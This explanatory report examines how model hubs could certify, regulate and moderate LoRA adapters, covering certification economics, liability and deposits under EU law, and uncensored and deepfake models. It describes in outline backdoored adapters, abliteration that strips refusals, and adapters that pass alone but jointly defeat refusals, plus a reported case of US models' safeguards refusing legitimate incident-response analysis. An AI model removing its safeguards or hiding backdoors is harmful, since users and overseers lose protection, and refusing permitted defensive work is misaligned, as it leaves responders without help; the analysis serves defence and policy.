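Suppose a market contains harmful goods as well as goods from 100 sellers that are worth between 0 and 1 to buyers, spread evenly. A certifier approves everything worth more than 0. Approved goods are worth 0.5 on average, so they sell for 0.5. Buyers assume that anything without a certificate is harmful and won't pay for it, so all 100 sellers will pay a fee of up to 0.5, and the certifier can collect 50.

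If the certifier published exact grades instead, a seller whose good is worth 0.3 would pay no more than 0.3. The most profitable fee would still be 0.5, but only the 50 best sellers would pay it, so the certifier would collect 25. It earns twice as much by hiding the differences between sellers. Buyers then learn only the minimum they need to know, and the makers of the best goods earn no more than the makers of mediocre ones.

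Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. However, *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) finds that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. On a model hub, an adapter's publisher would probably choose the laboratory and the test, so competition might produce many cheap certificates that all show a pass.

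### Factory auditors in Gujarat

Competition between certifiers made audits worse in the Indian state of Gujarat. Heavily polluting factories there must hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Auditors competed on price, and factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Taking and analysing all the required samples would have cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile factory, so presumably many auditors skipped some of them.

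Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 factories over two years. They left about half of the factories under the old rules. For the others, they made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
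- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers', ranging from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Under the old rules, 29% of audit readings falsely put a factory's pollution within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, perhaps because auditors thought very low readings would look suspicious. Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully when the factory wasn't paying them. Pollution also fell, mainly at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties.

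The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes support one another. For example, better pay alone might not have stopped an auditor from taking bribes, and repeat visits would have achieved less if factories could still choose a lenient auditor.

A model hub could copy the arrangement fairly directly. Publishers who wanted a certificate would pay into a fund, and the hub would assign a laboratory at random and have a second one repeat a fifth of the tests. If a repeat test always exposed a false report, a laboratory that faked ten reports would have an 11% chance of escaping detection (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). Adapters are also easier to recheck than factories, because an adapter's file stays the same while a chimney's emissions vary from day to day.

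Repeat tests only catch laboratories that lie or cut corners. If neither laboratory can detect a backdoor, both will honestly report finding nothing. The reform in Gujarat also depended on a regulator that punished polluters. A hub that took no action against adapters with bad results would give publishers less reason to fix them.

### eBay's badge for sellers

Certification has worked better on eBay, which measures its sellers' performance itself. Since 2009 it has awarded a Top Rated Seller badge to those who meet its standards. *Designing Quality Certificates* (Hui, Jin and Liu, 2022) cites earlier studies estimating that the badge raises prices by 3% on eBay's US site and buyers' willingness to pay by 7% on its UK site.

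Until 2016, eBay's criteria for its seller badge included customers' ratings, so sellers could lose the badge over delays that were the carrier's fault. In February 2016, eBay replaced most of these ratings with measures that sellers could control. Sellers had to dispatch at least 95% of orders on time, according to tracking data, and no more than 0.5% of orders could be cancelled or lead to a complaint that eBay settled against the seller.

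Over the next six months sellers improved on these measures. Those just below the new standard improved much more than those just above it, so the badge gave sellers a reason to meet the standard but little reason to exceed it. Xiang Hui and the other researchers told Sifat and Alam (2026), in *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do*, that platforms should expect this and watch for decline in whatever the badge leaves out. For adapters, the equivalent would be training on the certifying laboratory's test questions, so the laboratory would have to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly.

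eBay did not explicitly explain the badge's new criteria to buyers. They seem to have learned from experience how much to trust it, since it influenced them more in markets where eBay's measures closely matched what customers reported. Adapter users could likewise learn from experience whether a badge for image quality was reliable, but not whether a badge for the absence of backdoors was.

Making a badge harder to earn can benefit the worst sellers, because many decent sellers then lack one too. When eBay introduced stricter requirements in 2009, more sellers of very high quality entered the market, but so did more of very low quality, according to the American Economic Association's summary *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023). Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the standard for a badge rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Average quality then rises from 0.6 to 0.9 among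 sellers with a badge, and from 0.1 to 0.4 among those without one. If only a few adapters could earn a very demanding certificate, users would have less reason to avoid the rest, including the dangerous ones.

The 2016 redesign also shifted sales towards large sellers in some markets. To counter this, the researchers suggested certifying individual listings instead of sellers, so that a small seller wouldn't need a long sales history. Certifying listings would also suit a model hub, where a hobbyist may publish only one good adapter and an established account may be stolen. The hub should make the information hard to miss, because fewer than 1% of eBay's buyers ever looked at the page with a seller's detailed ratings.

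### Hygiene grades in restaurants

In January 1998, after a television report showed filthy kitchens, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose by about 5% as a result. Customers began to respond to hygiene, and a restaurant with an A took in 5% more than it would have with a B. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%. Dozens of cities and countries have since adopted similar grades, and advocates often cited the fall in illness.

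The illness figure also mattered because inspectors might have become more generous once a grade could hurt a restaurant's business. Scores would then have risen without any kitchen becoming cleaner, a possibility that fewer sick customers would rule out.

But Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that the grades probably did not cause the fall in illness. A large salmonella outbreak in Southern California had peaked around 1994, and cases were falling across the region when Los Angeles introduced the grades. When they applied the original study's method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same "effect". They did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue.

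In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion but reported that the fall was not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. The critics answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that adding just two earlier years of data removed any evidence of an effect. The critics have the stronger case, because a comparison that starts in 1995 leaves out the peak of the outbreak.

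The remaining evidence shows that a clear, compulsory grade can change where customers spend and what inspectors record, but it is less certain that the food became safer. Scores on an adapter certificate could likewise rise every year without anyone knowing whether fewer users come to harm.

### Certificates for AI in 2026

Organisations that develop or use AI can already obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. An auditor checks whether the organisation has procedures for assessing risks, assigning responsibility and correcting problems. The certificate covers how the organisation is managed, so it doesn't mean that anyone has tested a particular model. The organisation chooses and pays its auditor, as TRUSTe's members and Gujarat's factories did.

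Medical regulators come closer to certifying individual models. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews evidence that an AI-based medical device is safe and effective for a stated use. *Back to the Future*, an undated post on the US government's health IT site, reports that the FDA had cleared about 300 such devices, and the total has since passed 1,000. Since 2022, US law has also let manufacturers get specific planned changes approved in advance, so that not every update needs a new review. This process works for companies that can afford to prepare the evidence, but not for hobbyists who share adapters for free.

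*Back to the Future* compares certification with compulsory disclosure, such as the records that let Americans look up a used car's accidents and mileage. It also draws a lesson from US bank regulators, who first issued guidance on testing financial models in 2000 and broadened it after the 2008 financial crisis to cover how banks develop and use their models. A good model can still do harm in the wrong setting, and for adapters the setting includes the base model, the software and any other adapters the user has loaded.

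### What an adapter certificate could state

A useful certificate would describe exactly what the laboratory tested, so that a program could check whether the user is about to run the same thing. It would need at least the following details.

| What the certificate states | When it no longer applies |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the adapter's weights and configuration file | Someone changes either file |
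| Hash of the base model, including its numerical precision | The user loads another version or a smaller copy |
| Strength setting, chat template and other adapters loaded | The user changes any of them |
| Tests, number of prompts, and results for the base model with and without the adapter | Researchers discover a fault that the tests don't cover |
| Name of the laboratory, and who chose and paid it | The laboratory loses its accreditation |
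| Dates of the tests and of expiry | The expiry date passes |

The laboratory would sign the certificate so that nobody could alter it unnoticed. The hub would also need a public list of withdrawn certificates, because a laboratory may learn of a fault before a certificate expires.

Results for the unmodified base model matter because no model refuses every harmful request. Suppose the base model refuses 98% of them, and the laboratory wants an 80% chance of noticing if the adapter has lowered that rate. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of requests it has to send to each version is about

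n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the refusal rates without and with the adapter. A fall to 93% takes about 270 requests, and a fall to 97% takes about 3,800. A program can send these within hours, and another can grade most of the answers, so the test should be affordable for a popular adapter. Sending both versions the same requests and comparing the answers in pairs would usually reduce the number.

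A certificate of this kind could state that the adapter contains no executable code, matches its declared base model and preserves most refusals under the conditions tested. On backdoors, it could report only which detector the laboratory used and how often that detector misses backdoors or raises false alarms. A plain "safe" badge would hide the difference between these claims, and users would probably assume the strongest one, as visitors to TRUSTe's member websites seem to have done.

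### New base models and strength settings

An adapter may load without error on a base model it was never tested with. Loading only requires matrices of the same shape, and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B normally keep the original's shapes. A user could therefore load a certified adapter onto an uncensored version of the model. The adapter's hash would still match its certificate, but the test results would not apply to that combination.

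Many programs also let users choose how strongly to apply an adapter, by a factor s:

new weights = W + s·BA

At s = 0 the adapter has no effect, and at s = 1 it normally has the effect its publisher intended. Users of image models often adjust s to make a style subtler or stronger, and some adapters are also meant to work at negative values, for instance to remove detail instead of adding it.

Small changes in s can have sudden effects. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model refuses a request whenever an internal score is above 0. The base model's score for a dangerous request is 1, and the adapter lowers it by 0.8s. At s = 1 the score is 0.2, so the model refuses and the adapter passes the test. At s = 1.5 the score is −0.2 and the model complies. A laboratory could test several strengths and certify a range, just as medical regulators approve planned changes in advance, but it would still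 have to assume that nothing unexpected happens between the values it tested.

### Adapters used together

In the same simple model, two adapters can each pass alone but fail together, even if neither publisher has been dishonest. If each lowers the refusal score by 0.8, either one alone reduces it from 1 to 0.2, but both together reduce it to −0.6. A laboratory could give some warning by reporting how far each adapter lowers the score, as well as whether it passes.

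Other interactions give no warning at all, because the effect of two adapters is not simply the sum of their separate effects. In the attention operation, a model compares a list of numbers called a query, q, with another called a key, k. It multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results, which mathematicians write as q·k. If one adapter changes the query by Δq and another changes the key by Δk, the result is

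(q + Δq)·(k + Δk) = q·k + Δq·k + q·Δk + Δq·Δk

The last term appears only when both adapters are present. Let q = (1, 0, 0) and k = (0, 1, 0), and suppose one adapter adds (0, 0, 3) to q and the other adds (0, 0, 3) to k. The original result is 0, and it stays 0 with either adapter alone, but with both it is 9. Testing the adapters separately would never reveal this change, however often the tests were repeated. The example shows that separate tests can't guarantee a safe combination, but real models combine thousands of such operations, so it doesn't show how often combinations go wrong.

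Testing combinations directly soon becomes impractical. The number of pairs among n adapters is n(n − 1)/2, so 1,000 adapters make 499,500 pairs. At one minute of computing per pair, a single machine would need 347 days to test them all. Testing every pair with each adapter at five strengths would take nearly 24 years, and testing every group of three at a single strength would take 316 years. The 874 adapters in use on the commercial image service described earlier make 381,501 pairs.

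Laboratories could test only the most widely used combinations, if the companies that run adapters were willing to share usage figures. The software that loads adapters could then treat any other combination as untested, even if every adapter in it has a certificate. Publishers who recommend a fixed mix could merge it into one file and have that file tested, which would give the combination one hash and one set of results. People who adjust the mix for each image would have to work without a certificate.

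## Liability, deposits and duties on platforms

Ratings and certificates are meant to tell users which adapters are safe. Liability makes whoever causes harm pay for it, so publishers have a reason to be careful even if users can't judge the result. In the credence-goods experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, liability helped far more than letting buyers verify what they had received. But it works only against people whom a victim can find, prove a case against and collect money from.

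### What liability needs

Suppose that testing an adapter for lost refusals costs its publisher $50 in time and computing, and reduces the chance of a $20,000 loss to someone else from 1% to 0.2%. The test prevents $160 of expected harm, so it is worth doing. A publisher who never pays for harm gains nothing from it. One who might have to pay will test only if

i × c × a × $160 > $50

where i is the chance that the victim can identify the publisher, c is the chance of proving that the adapter caused the harm, and a is the share of the loss that the publisher can afford. The product of the three has to exceed 31%. Even if each were two thirds, the product would be just under 30% and the publisher would skip the test.

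An anonymous publisher of a free adapter is hard to identify. A hub may have only an email address and the IP addresses used to log in. For example, the person behind the AI agent that JFrog caught is still unknown.

Proving that an adapter caused harm is in one respect easier than with most products, because the file doesn't change. A victim who kept the prompts and settings could run them again with and without the adapter and show a court the difference. But few users keep such records, and someone whose passwords leak may have a dozen programs to suspect. It is also unclear which publisher should pay if two adapters fail only when used together.

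The other obstacle is that the person liable may be unable to pay. A hobbyist with $2,000 in savings can pay only a tenth of a $20,000 loss. Even if identification and proof were certain, testing would save this hobbyist only $16. The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. People who can't pay for all the harm they might do take too little care, because others bear the rest of the loss.

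### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and EU countries must write it into national law by 9 December that year, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

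The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) now treats software as a product, whether people download it or use it online. Its recitals, or explanatory paragraphs, name AI systems as an example but exclude mere information, such as e-books and source code. An adapter could count as either software or information, because it is only a table of numbers until a program loads it, but it then changes what the program does. Courts will probably treat it as software or as a component, since components can be intangible.

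Most hobbyists are exempt. The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and uploading software to an open repository is not commercial in itself. It becomes commercial if the supplier charges a price or requires personal data for purposes other than security or compatibility. A Civitai creator who sells early access for Buzz is therefore probably covered, while someone who gives away the same adapter on Hugging Face is not.

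If a company builds a hobbyist's free adapter into a product it sells, the company is liable for the adapter's defects and the hobbyist isn't. This is the most useful rule for adapters, because victims can usually find the company, and it is more likely than the hobbyist to have money and the means to test. The company can't reduce what it owes by blaming whoever planted a backdoor. It can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence might succeed for the undetectable backdoors described by Goldwasser and colleagues, but not for a backdoor that an available detector would have caught.

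Under the Directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property, or the loss or corruption of data they don't use for work. Privacy violations and purely financial losses don't count by themselves. A patient injured by a medical chatbot's advice could claim, but a company whose programming adapter added a security hole could not. Data protection law or national negligence law might still help victims the Directive doesn't cover.

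Claimants normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect or the link once the claimant shows it is likely. This should help people harmed by AI systems, though they still have to suspect the adapter.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) aims to prevent harm by setting security requirements for software and connected devices. Its main obligations apply from 11 December 2027, according to Digital Watch's *EU Commission’s new guidance to push Cybersecurity Resilience Act*. Since 11 September 2026, however, manufacturers have already had to report any serious security incident, or any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, within 24 hours. They must add details within 72 hours and later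 file a final report, according to Fermigier's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

The Act covers software that people run on their own devices but not software they use remotely, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Free software that the publisher doesn't monetise is also generally exempt, as the European Commission confirmed in guidance adopted in July 2026 (Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*), although the guidance isn't legally binding. A hobbyist can accept donations without becoming a manufacturer, provided the aim isn't profit. A company that sells adapters would normally have to support them for at least five years, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). That is a long commitment when many users move to a new base model within a year or two.

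Manufacturers that build free components into their products must exercise due diligence on them. They can look at a component's update history, search vulnerability databases or run extra security tests. They can learn little about an adapter's weights from its update history, and a backdoor in a hobbyist's LoRA is unlikely to be in any database, so a careful company would have to run security tests.

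The Act also creates a category of open-source software stewards: organisations, not individuals, that give lasting support to free software intended for commercial use and play a main role in keeping it viable. Stewards have lighter duties than manufacturers, but they need a documented policy for secure development and handling vulnerabilities (Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024)).

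Hugging Face could be a steward of its Transformers library, but it is less likely to be a steward of every adapter it hosts, because it doesn't play a main role in developing them. It is still unclear exactly which organisations count as stewards. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* criticises the Commission for not exempting organisations that give only incidental support.

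### When an adapter's maker becomes a model provider

The EU's AI Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when someone who modifies such a model becomes the provider of a new one. The usual test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For large language models, the Commission estimates the number of arithmetic operations as

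C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, counting repeats.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations (6 × 8 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens). A hobbyist who trains a LoRA for it on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, in three passes, would process 15 million tokens and use 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, a millionth of the original. The LoRA's true figure is about a third lower, because LoRA doesn't compute updates for the frozen weights.

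The table also shows the fallback threshold, which applies if the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the original took. The times assume one Nvidia H100 chip working at half its peak speed, as in one of the Commission's examples.

| | Training tokens | Operations | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 46 years |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ | 15 years |
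| Fallback threshold | 0.7 trillion | 3.3 × 10²² | 2 years |
| The hobbyist's LoRA | 15 million | 7.2 × 10¹⁷ | 24 minutes |

The hobbyist's training compute is more than 300,000 times smaller than the one-third threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that modifiers should become providers only in exceptional cases. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could in principle treat a smaller modification as a new model if that modification significantly changed the model's capabilities or large-scale risks.

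The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of how dangerous the change is. Qi and colleagues weakened Llama 2's refusals with a short round of fine-tuning on harmless data, and a backdoor doesn't need much training either. But a lower computing threshold would do little about backdoors, because a modifier who became a provider would mainly have to document the change, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the new training data. Many free models are exempt from the documentation requirement. The Act requires safety evaluations only for the most powerful models, which it describes as having systemic risk.

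### What hubs have to answer for

Under the Commission's guidelines, the person who uploads a model, not the repository that hosts it, is its provider. The Cyber Resilience Act also does not treat hosting alone as supplying a product. The Product Liability Directive can reach some online marketplaces, but only if they let consumers buy from traders and make the product look like their own or that of a trader under their control. Even then, a marketplace can avoid liability by naming a responsible supplier within a month. A hub for free adapters will rarely meet these conditions.

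Under the general rule in the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, a host isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, provided it acts quickly once it finds out. It must give people a way to report such content, but governments can't require it to monitor everything. A host that searches voluntarily keeps its protection. When HiddenLayer reported the fake OpenAI release, Hugging Face had to act or risk losing that protection, but the law gave it little reason to look for the file before then.

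Hosts in the United States have broader protection. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided, even if the website knew about it. Exceptions include federal criminal law and intellectual property. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), a federal appeals court relied on Section 230 to reject claims by people who had lost cryptocurrency to a malicious app in Apple's store. The same reasoning would probably protect a model hub.

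The protection doesn't cover a platform's own statements. In the Apple case, claims about the company's promises of safety fell outside Section 230, though they failed for other reasons. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, also in 2024, another appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech. A hub that gave a malicious adapter a "safe" badge, or put it at the top of a trending list, might therefore be easier to sue than one that only stored the file. This could discourage hubs from offering the signals that users want.

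### Deposits

A deposit could make anonymous publishers pay without anyone having to identify them. The publisher hands over money before uploading, as a substitute for the reputation that an established company has at stake, and loses it if someone proves that the adapter is malicious. If an attack brings in G and the chance of detection is p, a deposit D deters the attacker when

p × D > G, or D > G/p

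The fake Qwen2 campaign earned about $5,000. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the deposit would have to exceed $50,000 to deter such a campaign. If detection were half as likely, the deposit would have to be twice as large. No deposit would deter someone whose backdoor can't be detected.

The hub would also have to hold the money long enough for people to discover the harm. For Chrome extensions with malware, that took more than a year on average. At 10% interest, tying up $50,000 for a year costs an honest publisher $5,000. A 1% risk of losing the deposit by mistake costs another $500 on average. Almost every hobbyist would leave, as would students and most people in poorer countries, while a well-funded group like the one behind the XZ backdoor could pay the deposit.

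A smaller deposit might work if it grew with the adapter's audience. The most popular fake Qwen2 repository had 28,412 downloads, so the campaign earned at most 18 cents per download. At that rate, 500 downloads are worth up to $90 to an attacker, and a deposit of $900 would be enough. The hub could let anyone publish for free and ask for a deposit only when an adapter became popular. But attackers could spread their victims across many accounts, and a backdoor aimed at one bank might need only one download.

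No major app store or code registry appears to require a deposit that publishers forfeit for proven harm. Google charges a $25 registration fee but doesn't return it to honest developers. Steam, the largest store for PC games, comes a little closer by refunding its $100 fee for each game once the game has earned $1,000, but that refund depends on sales rather than safety. Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, does use forfeitable deposits. Its validators lose part of their deposit if they sign contradictory records, which a program can prove from the two signatures alone. Proving that an adapter contains a backdoor usually takes human judgement, so the hub would need an independent panel to decide disputes. Forfeited deposits should go to victims, because a hub that kept them would profit from finding publishers guilty.

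### The objection from hobbyists

Free-software developers warned about the Cyber Resilience Act as soon as the European Commission proposed it in 2022, and their argument applies equally to adapters. A volunteer earns nothing from an upload, so even a small legal risk or an evening of paperwork can outweigh the pleasure of sharing it. Attackers ignore the paperwork, so the publishers who stop uploading because of these duties could be mostly honest ones.

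Putting the duties on hubs doesn't fully avoid this. Suppose a good adapter is worth $1 to its user but only 5 cents to the hub, and a bad one does $200 of damage. A hub that had to pay for all the damage would reject any adapter with more than about a 1 in 4,000 chance of being bad, although users would be better off accepting risks of up to 1 in 201. The hub would reject adapters from unknown hobbyists first, because it has the least evidence about them.

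EU lawmakers largely accepted the objection. As Fermigier points out, the final text of the Cyber Resilience Act and the 2026 guidance spare individual contributors and projects that don't make money. They instead hold the company that profits from a free component responsible for it. A hobbyist can then publish an adapter without risk, and a company that wants to use it has to test it or take responsibility for the consequences. Some companies will avoid hobbyists' work altogether. As a partial remedy, the Act lets the Commission set up voluntary security attestations that a company could pay for on a hobbyist's behalf, but no such scheme existed by September 2026.

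This arrangement leaves out people who download a free adapter for themselves, because no company stands between them and the publisher. The Product Liability Directive allows EU countries to set up compensation funds for victims when nobody liable can pay, preferably without public money. A small levy on hubs could finance such a fund. If one adapter in 1,000 were malicious and each of those did $200 of damage, the levy would be 20 cents per adapter, too little to drive anyone away. The fund would repay some victims of defective products, but it would have to cover more than the Directive does to help people who lost only money or passwords. It also wouldn't deter attackers, because they would lose nothing when it paid out.

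## When the user wants the harmful modification

Ratings and certificates help people avoid adapters that would harm them, but they can't protect anyone from a person who downloads an adapter to harm somebody else. Someone who wants a model that will write ransomware, or make sexual images of a colleague, knows what the file does, and so does its publisher. The problem is therefore an externality, a harm to someone outside the exchange, rather than adverse selection.

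When users want a harmful adapter, better information can increase the harm. Suppose 1,000 people want an adapter that makes fake nude images of a real person, and only 40% of the available ones work. If each person tries one at random, 400 succeed. If ratings and sample images raise the success rate to 90%, 900 succeed and the harm more than doubles. A market full of adapters that don't work would protect the victim, because users who kept getting useless files would give up.

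### Uncensored models on Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. All three tags mean that someone has removed a model's safeguards. These models were about 0.2% of the hub, but some models without safeguards don't have these tags. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, describes how to find others by starting from a few known examples and tracing which models derive from one another or share training data.

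Abliteration relies on a 2024 discovery by Andrew Arditi and colleagues. They found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request, and that removing that part made the model much more willing to answer. The danger depends on what the base model can already do, because abliteration doesn't teach it anything new about crime. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model, produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were removed.

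Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October it removed a version of GLM-5.3 that the publisher had advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber". The same publisher kept another abliterated GLM-5.3 online. In the publisher's own tests, that model refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other publishers still advertised models for cyberattacks, and one said its model had produced working ransomware. Hugging Face did not tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed one model and left the others.

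A rule about what a model is designed for depends heavily on how the publisher describes the model, and a publisher can delete "offensive cyber" from the title without making the weights any less useful to a criminal. A ban on all uncensored models would be easier to apply, because a moderator can send a model harmful requests and count the refusals, but it would also affect people with good reasons to use one.

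Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops Heretic, a tool for removing refusals, says it simply turns a model into "an answering machine". He attributes most of the demand to legitimate research, according to a Taiwanese summary of the same investigation (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, agrees that unrestricted models help professionals investigate security flaws, but calls the collection on Hugging Face "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits do not justify the risks, because nobody can control a model after its release. Arditi feels torn and would like researchers to look for ways to customise models without removing nearly all their safeguards.

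When AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company's security team could not use leading US models to analyse the attack because of the models' safeguards. The team said these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to the technology news site The Stack. It instead ran GLM 5.2 on its own computers to examine more than 17,000 logs. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) describes the same episode. The episode is a good argument for open models but a weaker one for uncensored models, because the ordinary version of GLM 5.2 was enough.

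Much of the disagreement is about how much hosting matters. A skilled criminal can remove a model's refusals without help, so a ban on hosting already modified copies would be only a small obstacle to them. Woodward accepts this, but sees a large difference between criminals doing the work themselves and a platform offering the result to everyone. A ban would mostly stop people with less skill or patience, and it is unclear how many of them would otherwise do serious harm.

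### Adapters that imitate real people

Adapters used to make sexual images of people without their consent are much harder to defend. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found 34,439 models on Civitai tagged "celebrity", 80% of which were LoRA adapters. People had downloaded the models 14.9 million times since November 2022. Of the 100 most downloaded, 97 imitated women. Some of the models imitated people who were hardly famous, including one person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

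The tag shows that an adapter imitates a real person, but not that anyone used it to make sexual images. The researchers generated no images, and only 14.5% of the models also had the tag "sexy". That share probably understates the problem, because Civitai prohibited suggestive images of real people, which gave publishers a reason to be discreet. The rule applied only to images on the site, so an adapter with innocuous sample pictures was acceptable whatever users made with it elsewhere.

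Civitai's features encouraged publishers to compete. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) counts 33,804 adapters of real people, about 15% of all adapters on the site, and describes a leaderboard for creators of celebrity models. In 2023 Civitai also introduced bounties, which let users offer a reward for the best model of a named person. At least one was for someone with no significant public presence online, according to 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People*. Competition normally benefits customers by improving quality, but here a better likeness does more harm to the person depicted.

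Tips do not seem to have been the main motive. Models of real people had earned about $1,500 in tips, or roughly a hundredth of a cent per download. Hawkins and colleagues found 2,804 accounts that had uploaded at least one such model. One account had uploaded 975, almost 3% of the total, but half of the accounts had uploaded only one, so banning the most active publishers would have left many others.

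Civitai enforced some rules more firmly. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to produce photorealistic children. Training software often leaves the labels of the training images in a model's file. Wagner and Cetinic examined these labels in popular models and found that about 5.6% of the models with readable labels contained terms that usually refer to sexualised depictions of minors, often in cartoon form. A hub could search for such labels automatically, although a publisher could delete them before uploading.

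### Why a model is harder to moderate than a post

A moderator who sees an abusive photograph can judge the photograph itself. A model is also a tool, and most of what people make with it never appears on the hub. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, describe three things that a moderator could judge:

- the intended use, which the title and description may reveal
- the realised use, which the platform discovers after someone has misused the model
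- the potential use, which depends on what the model is capable of.

Intended use is the easiest to check, but also to disguise. Evidence of realised use comes only after someone has suffered, and an image rarely shows which adapter produced it. A strict rule about potential use would ban many ordinary image models, since someone could adapt them to make fake nudes.

Gorwa and Veale show how platforms have struggled with these choices. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful section of the forum 4chan. He let it post over 30,000 messages there and uploaded it to Hugging Face, which had no content policy for such a case. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, at first suggested keeping the model online with more warnings and without the features that made it easy to try. Staff later blocked access completely.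 They could find no licence or access control that would ensure people used the model only for research.

GitHub faced a similar problem with software for breaking into computers. In 2021 it removed code that demonstrated an attack on Microsoft's email server. Security researchers objected, partly because Microsoft owned GitHub and partly because they routinely publish such code once a fix is available. After consulting users, GitHub adopted a narrower rule that focused on people using its servers to deliver malware in active attacks. A model hub could not easily copy this rule, because people usually run a downloaded model on their own computers.

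Broad powers to remove models can also suppress legitimate ones. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that imitated China's leader, Xi Jinping, singing. Its staff cited the underlying software's licence, which banned "political activities". Many countries would treat the model's output as lawful satire. A ban on imitating any real person without consent would also block such satire. A ban limited to sexual imitations would allow it, but moderators would have to judge how people will use each adapter.

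### Payment firms and Civitai

Civitai made its largest rule change when it risked losing its income. Its service providers had pressured it before. In 2023, Civitai added filters to its image generator after an investigation by the news site 404 Media, and OctoML, which supplied the computing, also took measures against abuse. Users were soon told that a possible new supplier might restore adult images within a day, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*.

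Payment firms were harder to replace. In 2025 Civitai first stopped creators from earning money with content that imitated real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Is Banning AI Generated Incest and Diapers*. These changes were not enough, and from 23 May users could no longer buy Buzz or start memberships by credit card, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports. The day before, Civitai had announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person, including harmless ones. Its *Policy Update* (2025) described the removal as a requirement for continuing talks with specialist payment companies.

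Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 models, far more than it had removed under its earlier rules. That July, payment firms also put pressure on Tensor.Art, a rival to which many Civitai users had moved, and it announced "temporary" restrictions on pornographic and celebrity models (404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*).

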